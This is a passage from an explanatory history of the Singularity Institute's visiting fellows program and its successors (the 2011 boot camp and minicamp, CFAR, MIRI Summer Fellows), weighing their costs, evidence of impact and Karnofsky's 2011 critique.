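Muehlhauser has the most prominent later position in the table, but he is a doubtful example of the program's success because he arrived after it was due to finish. He became the institute's next leader, and Timelines reports that people credited him with making it more professional and improving its standing with donors. If he does not count as a former fellow, the program's best-documented successes are Grace and Kaj.

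Neither Grace nor Kaj clearly owed a career to the program. Grace wrote her thesis at a university and had been a fellow at Oxford, so at least two other institutions had encouraged the same interests. The evidence that the program helped is stronger for Kaj, because the organisation that had housed him later hired him. But people who apply to spend months at an institute devoted to AI risk already care about the subject, and some would have entered the field without the program. De Blanc, for example, had followed the institute for years before the program began.

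Blume's change of career has the clearest cause, since he said that Salamon's argument made him leave physics. It persuaded him before he had spent a day at the house, but the program gave him somewhere to go at once, and he might have gone back to his doctorate without it. He said that living there gave him better work habits, new technical skills and a driving licence.

The participants who are easiest to trace are unlikely to be typical, because people who publish research leave a trail of biographies and announcements that people who return to ordinary jobs usually don't. Salamon counted 15 LessWrong readers at the house in the summer of 2009, and only a few of them appear in the table. The comments that former participants left are a biased sample too. One wrote under the May 2010 call that they had "learned a hell of a lot" and now understood the field of existential risk instead of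 guessing about it. That is useful testimony, but a fellow who had wasted a summer would have had less reason to read or reply to a call for new applicants.

A fair test of the program's effect would compare the fellows with similar people who did not take part. The institute could have recorded which applicants it nearly accepted, then asked them and the fellows some years later what they were doing. If four in ten fellows and three in ten of the other applicants were working on AI risk, the program would account for about one fellow in ten. With a few dozen people in each group, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

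A count of research careers could also miss much of what the program did. Blume thought its purpose was to start a community that would go on working on the problem, and the two-week visitor expected to help mainly by giving money. A former fellow who went home, took a job as a programmer and donated every year would have done what several fellows planned, but would not appear on any list of researchers.

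## Costs, results and the courses that followed

People from the institute told Karnofsky in a February 2011 interview that the visiting fellows program cost about $15,000 a month. That is $180,000 a year, or 36% of the $500,000 they gave as the institute's total annual spending. They also said the program had "almost paid for itself" in donations. Karnofsky published their figures as rough estimates from a conversation, and did not change them even after Willey sent him an exact figure for the institute's 2009 income.

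### Checking the figures

Karnofsky's notes are inconsistent about who received a stipend. According to one line, Murray and every fellow received $1,500 a month on top of room and board. According to the next, only Murray, de Blanc and Rayhawk received the money, and the others got just room and board. The second version is more plausible, because ten stipends would have used up the whole $15,000, while three would have come to $4,500 and left $10,500 for housing and food.

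The total for the institute was probably too low. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page of data from the nonprofit's tax filings, lists expenses of $644,669 for 2010. A year of the fellows program would have cost 28% of that. The two totals would be closer if the people Karnofsky spoke to had subtracted the Singularity Summit's income from its costs. The institute earned $158,891 from its programs that year, probably all from the Summit, and subtracting this from its expenses leaves about $486,000.

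The 2009 tax filing is less helpful. It lists the fellows program as one of the institute's main accomplishments, next to the Summit and Yudkowsky's essays. But the outside reviewer warned in *SIAI* that the institute had spread the cost of its programs over more than one category, and asked it to itemize them in future. He also found that it had spent less in 2009 than in 2008, although it had opened the fellows' house and held a larger Summit. The money stolen in the theft that Willey uncovered that year would have paid for about eight months of the program at the 2011 rate.

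The claim about donations is harder to check. The institute received $756,002 in contributions in 2010, and according to the notes, $250,000 of a recent year's income came from Thiel. If his money arrived in 2010, the program would have had to bring in more than a third of the remaining contributions to cover its costs. Little of that can have come from the fellows if most were students or unemployed, as one commenter who knew the program wrote. It could have come from people who liked what they saw of the program. The reviewer of the tax filings, for example, became interested in supporting the institute after reading about the fellows and the course that replaced them, and gave $275 towards somebody's flight to the minicamp. But some donors would have given anyway, and the people making the claim stood to benefit if the program looked cheap.

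### Karnofsky's doubts

Karnofsky agreed with the institute that a badly designed AI could threaten humanity's existence and that a Friendly one would be enormously valuable, but he had doubts about the team. He saw few impressive achievements, meaning things that many people have tried to do and few have managed. He gave patents, commercial products and publications as examples, and thought the institute's existing papers, which were in philosophy, were of questionable relevance. He argued that if its people had rare insight and unusual rationality, they ought to be able to turn these into something an outsider could recognise, and that trying would also hold them to a standard other than their own intuitions.

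The institute's people accepted much of this. They said they were trying to publish in academic journals and find more prestigious allies, and that they had little to show partly because they had often changed direction. Yudkowsky, for example, had stopped designing a programming language called Flare when he decided it was the wrong problem. They were warier of patents and products, because sharing useful knowledge about building AI might help someone else build a dangerous AI first. Karnofsky replied that they could stick to harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation. Translation turned out to be more closely connected to general AI than he supposed. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as a translation system.

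The fellows program had done little to answer the criticism. The reviewer reproduced the institute's list of ten papers and talks "from SIAI fellows" in 2009, but five were talks by Salamon, Yudkowsky and Goertzel, and Shulman wrote or co-wrote three of the five papers. De Blanc is the only author listed as a visiting fellow. His paper was about whether an ideal AI's expected utility converges, meaning that the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, add up to a finite number. They don't always. For example, if the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the payoffs are 2, 4, 8 and so on, each outcome adds 1 and the total grows without limit.

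Some people had told Karnofsky that the institute deserved support however small its chance of success, because so much was at stake. In the interview, he rejected this argument as "Pascal's Mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money in return for a vast but very unlikely reward. The institute's people said they did not use the argument either, so they still had to show that their work had a reasonable chance of helping, as Karnofsky had asked.

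### Ten weeks of boot camp

About a month after the interview, in *Rationality Boot Camp* (2011), Murray told LessWrong readers that the institute had learned a lot from the fellows program and would try something different that summer. He planned ten weeks of training in mental skills, six days a week. Participants would get up, meditate, cook, attend lectures and exercise together. They would learn to draw, both to notice details they had previously missed and to discover that they could do something they had thought they couldn't. In Rejection Therapy they would build social courage by making requests they expected people to refuse. They would switch to new games every few days to practise learning. At the end, some of them would go to Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert.

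Murray also promised A/B tests, in which people do different versions of an exercise so the organisers can compare results. He hoped to start a tradition of evidence-based rationality training. The institute would pay for room, board and airfare.

This differed greatly from the fellows' house, where people mostly chose their own work. Murray did not explain the change, but the comments under his post suggest a reason. The commenter who knew the fellows program had a friend who thought the fellows he met outside the summer months were not "terribly practical or results-oriented". The commenter suspected that this was because so many of them were unemployed, and remembered a few of the summer fellows as more effective. The friend's impression is second-hand, but it fits what Blume and Kaj had said from inside the house about discipline and the lack of a timetable. Another reader defended the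 new plan, writing that open-ended, unstructured activities had worked surprisingly badly.

The most detailed objection was to the length. Assuming 11 hours a day, as in US Army basic training, one reader worked out that Murray would have to fill 660 hours. A typical college course has 42 hours of classes, so the organisers would be teaching the equivalent of nearly 16 courses, having never taught one like it. The reader recommended starting with a week or two. The organisers could then find out what went wrong before committing to ten weeks, and they could run two short camps in different ways and compare them, instead of changing a long one halfway through. Several people with jobs said they would love to come but could never get ten weeks off.

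A reader with training in education was worried about the tests. Schools often test whether pupils can solve a neatly stated mathematical problem, but not whether they would recognise one in everyday life. Similarly, a puzzle with a tempting wrong answer might identify a promising AI researcher without showing whether anyone had learned to change their own behaviour. The camp, which Salamon said had room for ten participants, was also too small for the comparisons Murray had in mind. If three of the five people who did one exercise improved, and two of the five who did another, the results would differ by only one person. In any case, people living in the same house would teach each other what they had learned.

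Others asked about consent. One reader, who had a firm policy of doing only what they had specifically agreed to, asked whether this would get them sent home. The organiser replied that he had not quite worked it out. He said he might describe the activities beforehand in as much detail as possible and give each person a fixed number of "outs", each good for skipping one activity. Another reader asked why the number should be fixed in advance. It would let people avoid a couple of things they dreaded, but anyone who had used up their outs would be under more pressure to do the next activity than if there were no limit. A third reader pointed out that a program for people assumed to be too cautious needs some way to recognise when an exercise is too much for them. Rejection Therapy also involved strangers, who had not agreed to take part.

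### The first week in Berkeley

One participant began a blog on the first weekend. *The first four days* (2011) describes a house of 11 people, with Murray teaching meditation, Salamon rationality and Muehlhauser body language. For Rejection Therapy, the writer asked people to swap T-shirts and went into at least three ice cream shops to ask for free ice cream. The writer found it fun but doubted that it was useful, and disliked that others had asked passers-by for money.

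In one of Salamon's sessions, everyone guessed the answer to an obscure question, such as the year a woman first orbited the Earth, then explained their reasoning to each other and guessed again. The aim was to notice what it feels like to change one's mind because of what other people know. The writer concluded that they personally had not adjusted enough, but nobody had kept proper records, so the group could not measure whether this was true or whether practice helped. This was a missed opportunity, because Murray had advertised the camp as a source of evidence.

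The writer got more from an exercise in giving the real reasons for a belief instead of the best available justification. For example, a person who thinks a text is in Arial might say that they remember choosing the font, or that it resembles text they have heard called Arial. Giving the real reasons is much harder with more deeply held beliefs. The writer expected to enjoy the summer but was "slightly skeptical" of learning much from the lessons.

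Salamon, whom the next commenter identified by her first name, replied in the comments. She suggested that the writer throw themselves into an exercise and judge it afterwards, because it is hard to change how one thinks while wondering whether the course is silly. She wrote that if the camp worked, it would be because participants actively shaped it, and that the institute was running it mostly to learn how to run such programs. Her advice is reasonable for a student, but it makes it harder to tell whether the course is any good, since the organisers can always blame a poor result on the student's attitude. Murray had promised a written curriculum and an account of what had gone wrong, most of which he expected to publish, but he left the institute at the end of the summer.

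### The minicamp and its measurements

The institute had meanwhile acted on the suggestion to run a short course. The house it rented for the boot camp came with a free week at the start, and Salamon used this for a minicamp, which she taught with Muehlhauser and Divia Melwani. The minicamp received 112 applications for a little over 20 places. The timetable had 16 three-hour sessions: eight on rationality, five on social skills and three on existential risk. The institute paid for everything except most people's flights.

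The clearest link to the fellows is in the announcement, which cites "the old visiting fellows program" as evidence that such ventures can be fruitful. It says the institute wanted more rational and effective people who could do research on existential risk, fund it or use their influence in other ways. This is close to the purpose Blume described in 2010.

The organisers also collected far more data on participants than anyone had on the fellows. On the last day they asked participants to rate statements from zero to ten. The median rating was 10 for being glad they had come, 7.5 for expecting their life to go significantly differently, and 7 for their beliefs having become more rational. But people who have just spent an intense week with new friends tend to give high marks, and nobody had measured the participants' rationality beforehand.

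Salamon also planned a better test. Participants filled in a long survey about their income, happiness, anxiety and friendships, as did a comparison group of applicants who had passed the first round of selection but not the last. Both groups were to answer it again a year later. She also recorded which of the rejected applicants had come closest to getting in. One reader argued that unless the organisers had picked the comparison group at random, any later difference might only show that they were good at spotting people who would do well. Salamon replied that they had admitted the 25 people they most wanted, and agreed that this weakened the data. She had considered choosing at random and hoped to try it at later events.

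Participants' own accounts were mostly enthusiastic. One wrote that negotiating for things had saved him over $1,000 that summer. Another, who had also taught some of the sessions, went from five hours of research a day to ten and won a $24,000 grant. A third gave a more mixed review. They had used the social training immediately, and found that strangers now smiled at them in the street, but were still working out how to use the rationality sessions to make better decisions. For this participant, the classes on clothes and body language were easier to apply than those closest to the course's purpose of improving people's judgement about existential risk.

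### The founding of the Center for Applied Rationality

In the spring of 2012 Salamon advertised three more minicamps under the working name Center for Modern Rationality, which soon became the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). She was planning the courses with two colleagues, one of them Julia Galef, and each received $3,000 a month. The minicamps cost $650 for three days or $1,500 for eight, with some scholarships, and Salamon said the fees would not cover the costs in the long run. She also hoped to recruit teachers from among the participants.

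The strongest connection between the fellows program and CFAR is the people they shared. Salamon ran the fellows' house, taught at both of the 2011 courses and led the planning for 2012. Ten years later she was still on CFAR's board, according to the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists. One of the other two directors was Michael Blume, presumably the former physicist who had lived in the house. Salamon has also been on MIRI's board for years, and ProPublica lists her as a board member in MIRI's filing for 2024.

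The purpose was also similar. In her first call for fellows, Salamon wrote that working with the group in Santa Clara "felt like I was learning to think". Teaching other people to think became CFAR's main business, but it kept its interest in existential risk. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* records that in January 2017 CFAR published case studies of its effect on existential risk through other organisations, including MIRI.

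The teaching shows less continuity. Fellows did some exercises to improve their reasoning, but the house had no fixed curriculum, and timed sessions on particular techniques began in 2011. Many people at the minicamp liked an exercise on the value of information. A commuter might wonder whether to try a new route that will probably add ten minutes to one trip. If there is a 20% chance that the route will save five minutes a day for the next 200 working days, trying it will save 200 minutes on average, far more than the ten minutes it would probably lose. The lesson is that people often forget to multiply by how many times they will use what they learn. Salamon's group was still refining such lessons for the 2012 camps.

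CFAR carried out the more rigorous test that Salamon had wanted. In the summer of 2012 it ran a randomized experiment on its workshops and also surveyed participants' friends, who were less likely to exaggerate the benefits. It repeated the surveys a year later. A CFAR researcher later admitted that the organisation should have shared the results once it had them. The delay was a serious failing because the results were much better evidence than testimonials of whether the courses worked.

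Donors funded the work on a larger scale than before. In July 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, awarded CFAR $1,035,000 over two years, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. That is about $43,000 a month, nearly three times the monthly cost of the fellows program. CFAR also received a separate grant of $304,000 for a summer program.

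### Summer fellows and later training programs

CFAR and MIRI again combined reasoning courses with AI research in the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which CFAR first ran from 7 to 26 July 2015, according to Timelines Wiki. In summer 2019, the program's fifth year, the two organisations invited mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers to a venue in Bodega Bay, California, for about two weeks. Participants had free food and lodging, took CFAR's classes, learned how MIRI saw the problem of AI safety and then spent several days doing research with its staff. The two organisations also ran five-day workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists. They held the first in February 2018 and were running one about every two months by 2019.

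| Program | Dates | Usual length | Cost to participants | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting Fellows | 2009–2011 | One week to three months | Free, with help for airfare | Projects that fellows largely chose themselves |
| Minicamp | May–June 2011 | One week | Free except for most flights | Classes |
| Rationality Boot Camp | June–August 2011 | Ten weeks | Free, including airfare | Classes and exercises |
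| 2012 minicamps | May–July 2012 | Three or eight days | $650 or $1,500 | Classes |
| MIRI Summer Fellows | Yearly from 2015 | Two to three weeks | Free food and lodging (2019) | Classes and AI research |
| AI Risk for Computer Scientists | From 2018 | Five days | Not stated | Classes and discussion of AI risk |

The summer fellows resembled the original fellows more than CFAR's ordinary students did, because they lived with researchers and worked on the institute's own questions. Their organisers had also succeeded the people who ran the original fellows' house. But the new organisers chose applicants for technical ability and gave them a timetable, which the earlier program had largely not done. CFAR's courses came between the two programs, and the summer program's classes derived from them.

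Like the fellows program, MATS, a program in Berkeley that trains AI safety researchers, brings newcomers together for some weeks or months to work on the risks of AI. It began about a decade later, through the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and is built around mentors who supervise each participant's research. None of the announcements and accounts of the fellows program and the courses that followed it connects them to MATS. The resemblance alone is weak evidence that MATS descended from the fellows program, because people preparing newcomers for a small field have good reasons to house them together near the experts.
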